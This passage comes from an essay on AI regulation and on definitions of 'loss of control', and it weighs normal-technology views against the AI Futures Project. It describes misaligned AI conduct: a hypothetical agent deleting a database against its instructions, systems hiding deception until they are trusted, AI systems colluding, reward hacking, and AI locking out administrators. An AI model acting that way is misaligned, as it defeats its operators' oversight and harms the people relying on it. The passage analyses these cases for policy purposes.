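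| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can stop what | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Trained staff can interrupt a system; authorities can take it off the market | Incident reports and fines |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | In force | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Incident reports and fines |
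| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Nobody | Makers compensate injured people |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only the companies themselves | Audits and board reviews, without penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The government can block a dangerous model | Independent organisations evaluate models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The government can refuse to approve a release | Independent organisations evaluate models |
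| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government can block a release or order an emergency halt | Safety standards, civil penalties, developer liability, limits on capability growth |

Only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act so far, and the other two main proposals have no Republican sponsor. A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

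### Resilience or restricted release?

Normal-technology writers don't welcome every kind of legal control. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the wisest pieces he had seen about AI, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He suggested in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) that many arguments about AI policy are about whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. Since even developers don't know in advance what their models will be able to do, he thought AI "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep dangerous products off the market.

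Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, conceding that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they offer three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They hold that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has and the more workable the alternatives are.

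By this standard, the approval of medicines is mildly extraordinary, since it restricts a company before anyone has shown that its drug does harm. Few people object, because a legislature set up the system and the company is responsible for its own drug. The MONITOR Act would be similar if the worry is that a model will do harm by itself. If the worry is that criminals will use the model, the case against the Act is stronger, because it would restrict the company instead of the criminals. Emergency orders to halt a model come closer to having the third feature, although Congress would have passed any statute that defined when officials could issue them.

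Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting release mainly because they think it wouldn't work for long. They compare it with nuclear nonproliferation, which has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation could achieve something because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The basic methods are well known, and models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict first the downloadable models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

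Kapoor and Narayanan want people who propose restrictions on a technology to say where they would stop. In their account, American officials tried for years to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They acknowledge that in other cases people have accepted new government powers, as they did after terrorists began using dynamite.

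Kapoor and Narayanan would instead put most of the effort into resilience. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down large websites. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patches and rewards for people who reported flaws. Software has long been better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and its makers made it freely available, which helped defenders because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would act at the later steps an attacker still has to complete, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example, these measures work without anyone having to know where the next attack will come from.

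A drawback of resilience is that it needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record at this as underwhelming. They say that both camps want transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, but that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. They expect governments to turn to harsher, less effective measures if officials do not improve.

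Restricted release can support resilience. A hospital can use a few months' delay to repair its systems before attackers get a new tool, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing before release partly for that reason. Their argument is strongest against relying on delay alone, and it concerns misuse. If the danger is a misaligned model inside the company that built it, the existence of similar models elsewhere is no reason to leave that one unchecked.

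### The missing quadrant

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), to study how institutions should change. Their announcement charts views about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and habit. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle rank high on the first measure and low on the second, while people who want technology to fit existing professions and rules rank the opposite way. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and think too few others do.

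In their example of drug development, Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials limit how soon AI can produce new cures, but also ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. This question is useful because delay doesn't by itself make a technology safer. A regulator has better control if it can tell good drugs from bad ones in one year rather than eight, provided the faster answer is as reliable. Patients and companies also have less reason to try to avoid a faster approval process.

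The chart is less fair to some of the AI industry's critics. Kapoor and colleagues group critics who mainly want to slow capability growth with those who ignore institutions, but a critic may want slower growth precisely because legislatures and courts are slow. The SAFE AI Act fits this reasoning, since it combines possible limits on capability growth with liability, testing and incident reports.

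### When the damage is too large to pay for

The threat of liability weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A precaution costing $20 million would halve it, saving society $50 million. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and the precaution would save it $5 million. A company that cares only about money won't buy it. A severe enough catastrophe might also destroy the courts that enforce liability.

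In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in which courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. The added damages would reflect the larger risk the company had run, so it would pay for part of the catastrophe before it happened. American courts might not go far enough, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. After a near miss that did $1 million of harm, a court could probably add up to about $9 million, which is small compared with a risk worth $100 million a year. The proposal also wouldn't help if a dangerous practice never produced a near miss that anybody noticed.

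Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. American nuclear plants must carry it and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps what the whole industry pays, so victims or taxpayers would still bear the worst losses. Somebody needs the power to act before harms that large occur. Normal-technology writers could reply that this is why they recommend a broad set of defences, and liability still gives companies a reason to prevent the much more common accidents whose damage a court can value in money.

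### Use inside AI companies

Approval rules that apply only when a model is released don't control how AI companies use their newest models internally. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, which would come after any internal use. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since its preamble excludes models used only for internal purposes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights.

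ARI and its co-signatories asked for models to be examined before internal deployment too, and the SAFE AI Act would provide for this. The regulator would then have to define when internal deployment begins, because a model that engineers are still testing may already be writing some of the company's code. Evaluators inside the company are more likely to notice this than officials who wait for an application, but they could also grow close to the people they are meant to check.

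Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. These results are evidence about how soon companies could use AI to speed up their own progress without people. They are less relevant to ordinary accidents inside companies, because an agent that can't write a good paper may still have enough access to do damage.

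### Doctors and lawyers who didn't ask

The AI Futures Project thinks the sepsis tool is an outdated example. A hospital that wanted one had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software and train its staff, which gave people many chances to object, whereas a doctor who wants advice from a chatbot can just open it. The group cited surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 79% of legal professionals used AI, and added that one of its members, a doctor, thought the medical figure was about right.

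Other surveys also show AI use rising, but not always by as much. The American Medical Association found that 66% of doctors used some kind of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, but its question covered paperwork as well as clinical decisions. The American Bar Association found that about 30% of lawyers used AI in 2024, which is nearly three times the 11% of a year earlier but far below 79%. Hospitals and law firms did not decide on most of this adoption in advance.

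Professional duties partly answer the objection, because they apply whatever tool the doctor or lawyer uses. They work best when mistakes are easy to see. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look up citations and can discover that a cited case doesn't exist. But if a doctor accepts a slightly worse treatment plan from a chatbot, the doctor and patient may never find out. Hospitals can respond by offering approved tools that keep records, which would at least make their use visible.

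Patients can also use AI without a doctor. The AI Futures Project quotes a popular online post calling ChatGPT "a shockingly good doctor". Someone who follows ChatGPT's advice at home has no professional to hold responsible and no hospital committee to protect them. They depend mainly on the company that runs the chatbot and whatever product liability law applies to it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

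David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem would be the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

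Institutional controls act at different points on this timeline. A regulator who requires approval early may test for the wrong problem, such as dust. A court that awards damages years later knows much more, but by then the product may be in every hospital. New laws are also slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI. The power to issue emergency halting orders, however, would begin almost immediately.

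Collingridge advised people to keep control of a technology by preferring decisions they could easily correct later. He called this "corrigibility", decades before AI researchers applied the word to machines. A hospital can follow his advice by trying a sepsis tool on one ward while keeping its old procedures. Incident reports also help, because people learn about problems sooner, while change is still fairly easy.

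Collingridge's advice creates problems for both camps. A licensing system may be hard to dismantle once companies and officials have adapted to it, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about escalating government powers. But nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, while a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. By Collingridge's standard, this is a reason to wait longer before publishing a new model's weights than before offering it as a service, even if a similar model will be freely available a few months later.

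## What counts as losing control?

Companies can report a loss of control, and officials can respond to one, only if they know what it is. Other industries offer little help because they use the phrase in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that it can mean a skid in the car industry and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a lost radioactive source.

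Writers on AI disagree almost as much. Suppose a hotel chain asks an AI agent to tidy up its booking software and tells it not to touch the live data. The agent deletes the bookings database anyway. Within an hour an engineer notices, cuts off the agent's access and stops it, and the agent doesn't resist. The chain restores most of the bookings from a backup but permanently loses a day's worth. The incident costs the chain $200,000, and nobody gets hurt. By Chin and colleagues' broad standard, the chain briefly lost control of its records, because it wanted to keep them intact and failed. Most definitions of AI loss of control are stricter.

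### No clear way back

Probably the best-known definition comes from a series of reports that began after governments met to discuss AI safety in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "loss of control" for a hypothetical future in which AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the second condition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

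Regaining control may be "extremely costly" because of what people would have to give up, even if they know how to do it. For example, the only way to stop a system might be to shut down every large data centre for a month. The 2025 wording, "no clear path", arguably excludes this case because everyone can see the path, but the 2026 wording includes it. The hotel chain's case fails both tests, since one engineer regained control within an hour. Bengio and colleagues also explicitly distinguish the scenarios they discuss from today's systems behaving in ways nobody intended.

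The word "anyone's" also excludes cases in which someone other than the developer controls the model. If a thief steals a model and runs it, the developer can no longer stop it, but the thief can. This is theft, and perhaps misuse, but not a loss of control in the reports' sense.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* distinguished active from passive loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). In active cases, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive cases, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or feel pressure from competitors. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only active cases, while its chapter on human autonomy covers some of the passive ones.

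Bengio and colleagues think an active loss of control would require AI systems to be capable of undermining human control, have a tendency to do so, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Alignment researchers mostly try to prevent that tendency, while normal-technology writers would mostly limit the opportunity. Both camps contributed to the report. Kapoor was in the writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. They don't necessarily endorse its wording.

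A broader version appeared in July, after a conference in Singapore with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) kept "no clear path to regaining control" and included both passive and active cases. It dropped "such as AGI" from the 2025 edition's phrase "advanced AI systems such as AGI", which makes it clearer that a system could qualify without matching people at most kinds of work. The glossary defines control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. On that reading, a misaligned system is out of control only when people can no longer correct it. The hotel chain could still correct its agent, so the database deletion doesn't count as loss of control under this definition either.

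### Failing to direct, stop or report

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code's definition of loss of control, which Barrett and colleagues quote, covers the danger that humans will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

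This wording doesn't require the loss to last. The hotel chain could shut its agent down but had failed to direct it reliably, so on a literal reading the deleted database counts as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a similar real deletion, but they doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. Their best argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One day's lost bookings would not have that impact, but the underlying fault might if thousands of companies used the same model.

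A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has a much wider definition. An AI system would meet it by doing any one of several things, including behaving contrary to its instructions, departing from its operators' rules or working beyond its intended scope. Only the last item in the bill's list mentions harm to humanity. The deleted database clearly counts. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words when somebody asks for 200 would count too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, similarly treats a chatbot that gets around one of its own safeguards as technically a loss-of-control event, and quotes a policy specialist who calls the term "poorly defined to date".

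The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control by what the system's operator can still do. An AI system must depart so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unintended outcomes. The summary refers to reverting outcomes, but the introduction refers to returning the system to an earlier safe state. The hotel chain could easily restore its system, but it couldn't fully reverse the outcome because it had lost bookings. On the natural reading of either version, though, the operator must have lost all three abilities, and the engineer could still limit the damage, so the hotel case wouldn't count as loss of control.

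*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The hotel chain's case probably doesn't count, because its consequences were unintended but nowhere near catastrophic. The same mistake by an agent in charge of a hospital network's records might count, even if somebody caught it in time, because the definition requires only the potential for catastrophe. "Adequately" and "potentially" both leave a lot to judgement, and the report recommends that governments agree on a clearer definition.

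California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law doesn't define loss of control, so in practice most cases may depend on whether someone was killed or injured. The hotel chain's incident does not qualify, because nobody got hurt. If a hospital's agent deleted allergy records and a patient died, officials would have to decide whether the hospital had lost control of the model or had merely used a faulty product.

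SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents even if no one is injured. They must report a model that deceives them in order to undermine their controls, if it does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Deviation, bounded and strict

Stix and colleagues tried to infer what people mean by loss of control from the scenarios people describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system might cause some outcome. They kept the passages that fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 editions of the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The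 other eight included engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.

They then graded the scenarios by severity, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. They compared interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. So the hotel chain's event has low persistence, even though some bookings are gone for good.

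The result is a scale with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. It covers events costing less than about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

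Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely disrupting hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow.

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 assessment of threats to the United States, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. On their graph, a cost of $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic:

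score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

The hotel chain's $200,000 scores 36 and the $1.4 billion line scores 62, although the second sum is 7,000 times larger. Anyone who looked only at the graph might think the two sums were fairly close.

This threshold is open to question. The same 2011 assessment used a much lower figure, $100 million, for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would far exceed that figure, even adjusted for inflation, but Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. They say that none of their boundaries is exact.

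A bigger problem is that they did not measure persistence separately from severity. They used the same cost estimate for both, reasoning that harm usually costs more the longer it lasts. This is reasonable for blackouts and recessions, but it means the graph has only one dimension. If a copy of an agent kept running on a computer that nobody could find, and did nothing harmful, nobody could regain control of it, so it would seem to meet the literal wording of the 2026 safety report. But it would cost almost nothing, so the graph would place it among the trivial deviations. Barrett and colleagues mention a view on which losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, and someone who holds that view would object strongly to this placement.

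Stix and colleagues also argue that "loss of control" doesn't normally cover small events, because the cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion. This is weak evidence, because they searched for writing about the consequences of future AI, and people who write about that have little reason to describe a lost day of hotel bookings in detail. The argument from the Code's rules on systemic risk is much stronger.

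*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people might never regain control and still survive, perhaps in a society where they no longer matter much. The strict degree does not clearly cover this outcome. Stix and colleagues set their upper line at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That concept could include such a future, but their examples are about extinction. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain for their method.

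### Gradual disempowerment

Safety researchers have studied that possibility too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. David Krueger, one of the co-authors, had earlier worked with Andrew Critch on a definition of control that centred on the off switch, but the loss of influence described in the newer paper could happen even if every off switch worked.

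Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but even more because the institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay let workers buy things. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, less money will reach people through wages, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

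Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need to listen to its citizens. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, although it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

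"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income doubles while the whole economy grows twentyfold, with AI systems directing the rest. People are richer but relatively disempowered, because their share of income has fallen from 100% to 10%. The paper's example from culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom now make more elaborate traditional art and reach wider audiences than before, but have little influence in the states where they live. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

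Kulveit and colleagues argue that even people who notice this may struggle to stop it, because a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, that replaces lost wages, but people then depend on the government just when it no longer depends on them. All this could happen while each AI system does exactly what it is told, so aligning individual systems would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

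Critics have questioned how the process would keep going. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption deserves scrutiny, because people who are losing their incomes would still have votes for some time and could use them to slow the technology down. These accounts also depend on AI competing with people at nearly all mental work, including new kinds of work. If enough people move into specifying and supervising what AI does, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and employers can't manage without them, institutions will still need people.

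Normal-technology writers should still find this meaning of "loss of control" familiar, because it concerns institutions and resembles Langdon Winner's worry about technology that people can't give up. The Singapore Consensus lists it as one way loss of control could come about. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would take place after development, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for other reasons, but they rely on institutions to keep AI under control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the institutions would keep serving people. A company could enforce every permission it sets for its AI systems and still contribute to gradual disempowerment by replacing its staff.

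### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Who loses control? | Over what? | How bad must it be? | Can people regain it? | Must the AI act against people? | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Everyone | AI systems | Not fixed | No clear path | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, safety report, 2026 | Everyone | AI systems | Not fixed | At extreme cost or never | Yes, in the cases it covers | No |
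| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Everyone | Advanced AI systems | Not fixed | No clear path | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | A model | Enough for a systemic risk | Not fixed | No | Literally yes, in context no |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | An AI system | Mostly not fixed | Not fixed | No | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator | A system and its effects | Not fixed | Not by the operator | No | No |
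| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Those overseeing the AI | An autonomous AI | Potentially catastrophic | Not fixed | No | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Not fixed | A frontier model | Death or injury | Not fixed | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues, bounded or strict | Not fixed | An AI system | About $1.4 billion or more | With difficulty or never | No | No, it is a deviation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | Economy, culture and states | Lasting loss of influence | Effectively never | No | No |

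Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill clearly covers the deleted database. Most of the other definitions exclude it, but for different reasons, so a small change to the story could make one apply without the others. If a guest had died because of the lost records, SB 53 might apply, but the safety report's definition still would not. The report's definition might apply instead if nobody could find or stop the agent.

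Almost none of these definitions requires an AI with hostile goals. Stix and colleagues, for example, allow that an ordinary malfunction in a perfectly aligned system could cause a bounded or even a strict loss of control. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy may therefore still have good reason to worry about loss of control in most of these senses.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A wide definition produces many reports. If the Loss of Control Observatory's July rate of more than 300 a month continued, and each report took one person a week to investigate, a regulator would need about 80 full-time investigators. Nearly all of them might spend their time on cases like the hotel chain's. Stix and colleagues worry that calling such cases "loss of control" is crying wolf, and would lead people to see the whole subject as speculation.

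A narrow definition has the opposite problem. Under the 2026 safety report's wording, nobody can be sure that a loss of control has happened until regaining control has proved extremely costly or impossible. By then, reporting it to the regulator is of little use. The definition describes well what people should prevent, but they can't use it as an early warning. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations they don't count as loss of control may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something much worse. The hotel chain's agent might have misread an ambiguous instruction, or it might have a general tendency to ignore restrictions that get in its way. Only an investigation could show which, and the tendency would matter far more in an agent with access to a power grid.

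Narrow and wide definitions suit different purposes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* defends the narrow one for emergency response, because a catastrophe needs different treatment and urgency. That seems right, since lost hotel bookings don't justify shutting down data centres. A duty to report incidents can use a wider definition, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary shutdown. Aviation authorities already separate accidents from incidents that could have become accidents, and learn from both. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study by Stix and colleagues, recommends different legal duties for different degrees of loss of control, to avoid both overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious ones.

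The Institute for Security and Technology tries to combine the two. It keeps a fairly narrow definition of loss of control but tracks seven warning signs, such as deception and unauthorised attempts to acquire resources. Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. Isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2. The hotel chain's case would fit there if an investigation found one of the signs. However, the description of level 4 includes "measurable harm", and the $200,000 in the hotel chain's case is measurable. Officials using the scale would need to know whether harm alone is enough for level 4 or whether that level's other features, such as widespread incidents, are also required.

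Somani and colleagues found the same gap in AI companies' safety frameworks, which had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Even with a shared definition, somebody would still have to decide who investigates at each level, who can order a system to stop, and how much evidence they need.

None of this would help much with gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an incident to report. A year in which wages fell from 60% of GDP to 59% would not look like an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking slow changes in measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Even with good figures, people would have to decide in advance how large a change should worry them, because by the time everyone agreed they had lost control, they might no longer have the influence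 to regain it.

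## Can AI be controlled without being aligned?

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim about safety is that people can keep AI under control even if nobody knows how to give it the right goals. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project disputes the claim, and some researchers go further, arguing that no method could control a superintelligent system.

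Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can be controlled without being aligned depends on a few premises, above all that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In their Knight Institute essay, they admit that the prospect of building a vast artificial mind and then keeping it in a box is terrifying. They consider control much more tractable than that because they expect no AI system to be much more capable than people assisted by AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that if AI stays that limited, control without alignment might work indefinitely.

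Much of the dispute is therefore about which systems people will have to control. But some of the objections also apply to AI only somewhat more capable than today's.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for layered defences with a criminal who uses AI to write a phishing email, which tricks somebody into giving away a password. The model lacks the information to distinguish a persuasive marketing email from a fraudulent one, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much. Mail filters, browsers that warn about fake websites and staff who know what to look for still help, just as they did when people wrote the emails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such defences to work against a misaligned AI system too. If it tried to steal money, it would face the same passwords and financial checks as a human thief.

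Layers work very well if they fail independently. If four independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if something makes all four fail together 1% of the time, about one attack in 100 succeeds, and improving the individual layers hardly changes that.

Several layers of defence could fail together if they rely on similar AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI because it helps them find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The AI Futures Project replies that this doesn't help if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on AI systems for protection against the other, and the systems make a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project accepts that defence might be possible if only some systems are misaligned.

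Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a related danger. If an AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data everywhere at once. They see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power, and it is one of their reasons for wanting AI to be decentralised.

The AI Futures Project's best-known answer borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. He said that a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect anyone whose opponent isn't Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and that nothing will protect anyone whose opponent is. The group argues that ordinary security depends on assumptions people rarely notice, and that a hostile superintelligence would violate all of them. People assume that their spam filter isn't plotting against them, that no attacker will spend a government's budget on them, and that hackers won't overthrow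 the legal system. Intelligence agencies do face opponents of this kind, and besides securing their computers, they work hard to make sure that their own staff aren't enemy spies. The AI Futures Project treats this vetting of staff as the equivalent of alignment.

The analogy also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Intelligence agencies vet their officers, but because vetting sometimes fails, they also follow the principle of least privilege and tell each officer only what he or she needs to know. Mossad is dangerous partly because it already has money, staff and weapons, whereas a new AI system has only the access that people give it or that it manages to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to stop it from ever becoming that kind of opponent. The joke shows that this plan has to work early, since mail filters would be little use once the system had become one, but it doesn't show that the plan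 will fail.

### What a clean record is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI systems will have to prove reliable in minor tasks before people trust them with more important ones. The AI Futures Project replies directly that organisations are often careless. It mostly leaves the harder objection, that a system might behave well only until people trust it, to *AI 2027*.

A made-up example shows what a good record can and can't establish. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new system is reliable, a 40% chance that it is careless, and a 10% chance that it is waiting, meaning it will behave perfectly until it has more power. A careless system makes a visible mistake in 1% of its tasks. The company gives the system 500 minor tasks and sees no mistakes. A careless system would do this well only about 0.7% of the time. The system then passes a separate test for deception,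 which detects half of all waiting systems and never flags any other kind.

| The system is | At first | After 500 tasks without a mistake | After passing the test as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| Careless | 40% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Waiting | 10% | 17% | 9% |

The 500 tasks almost rule out carelessness, so the company was right to begin with minor work. But because a waiting system always passes, they also raise the chance that the system is waiting, from 10% to 17%. Another 5,000 tasks would leave that chance at about 17%. The test for deception lowers it, but only to slightly below 10%.

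The result depends heavily on the initial 10%. A company that began with one in a million would end with about the same risk, and might reasonably ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a very low figure. They argue that some designs are especially prone to misalignment, such as agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period. One such agent, playing a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect agents like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended work. That is a good reason not to fear an agent that obviously misunderstands its task, but it is less reassuring about one that works well, since people are likely to give it more responsibility.

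The answer therefore depends largely on whether developers can detect deception, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "a mere engineering problem". They concede that the value of examining a system's internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in that research.

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, gave a gloomier account of the state of this work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught their models to do well on the tests. In the example, the company wouldn't know whether its test caught half of all waiting systems or none.

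Deception could still be an engineering problem, because engineers often start without good methods and improve what they build by seeing how it fails. Aircraft became safe this way, although many people died. The AI Futures Project wants people to prepare for a world in which they get only one chance to deal with the biggest risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many smaller failures first, and expect people to learn from them. Whether anyone can still correct the first serious failure may matter more than how hard it is to detect deception.

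### Can AI improve itself past the limits?

The AI Futures Project doubts that AI can be controlled without being aligned, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 it expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, eventually producing systems so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. It therefore sees control mainly as a measure for the early period. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better.

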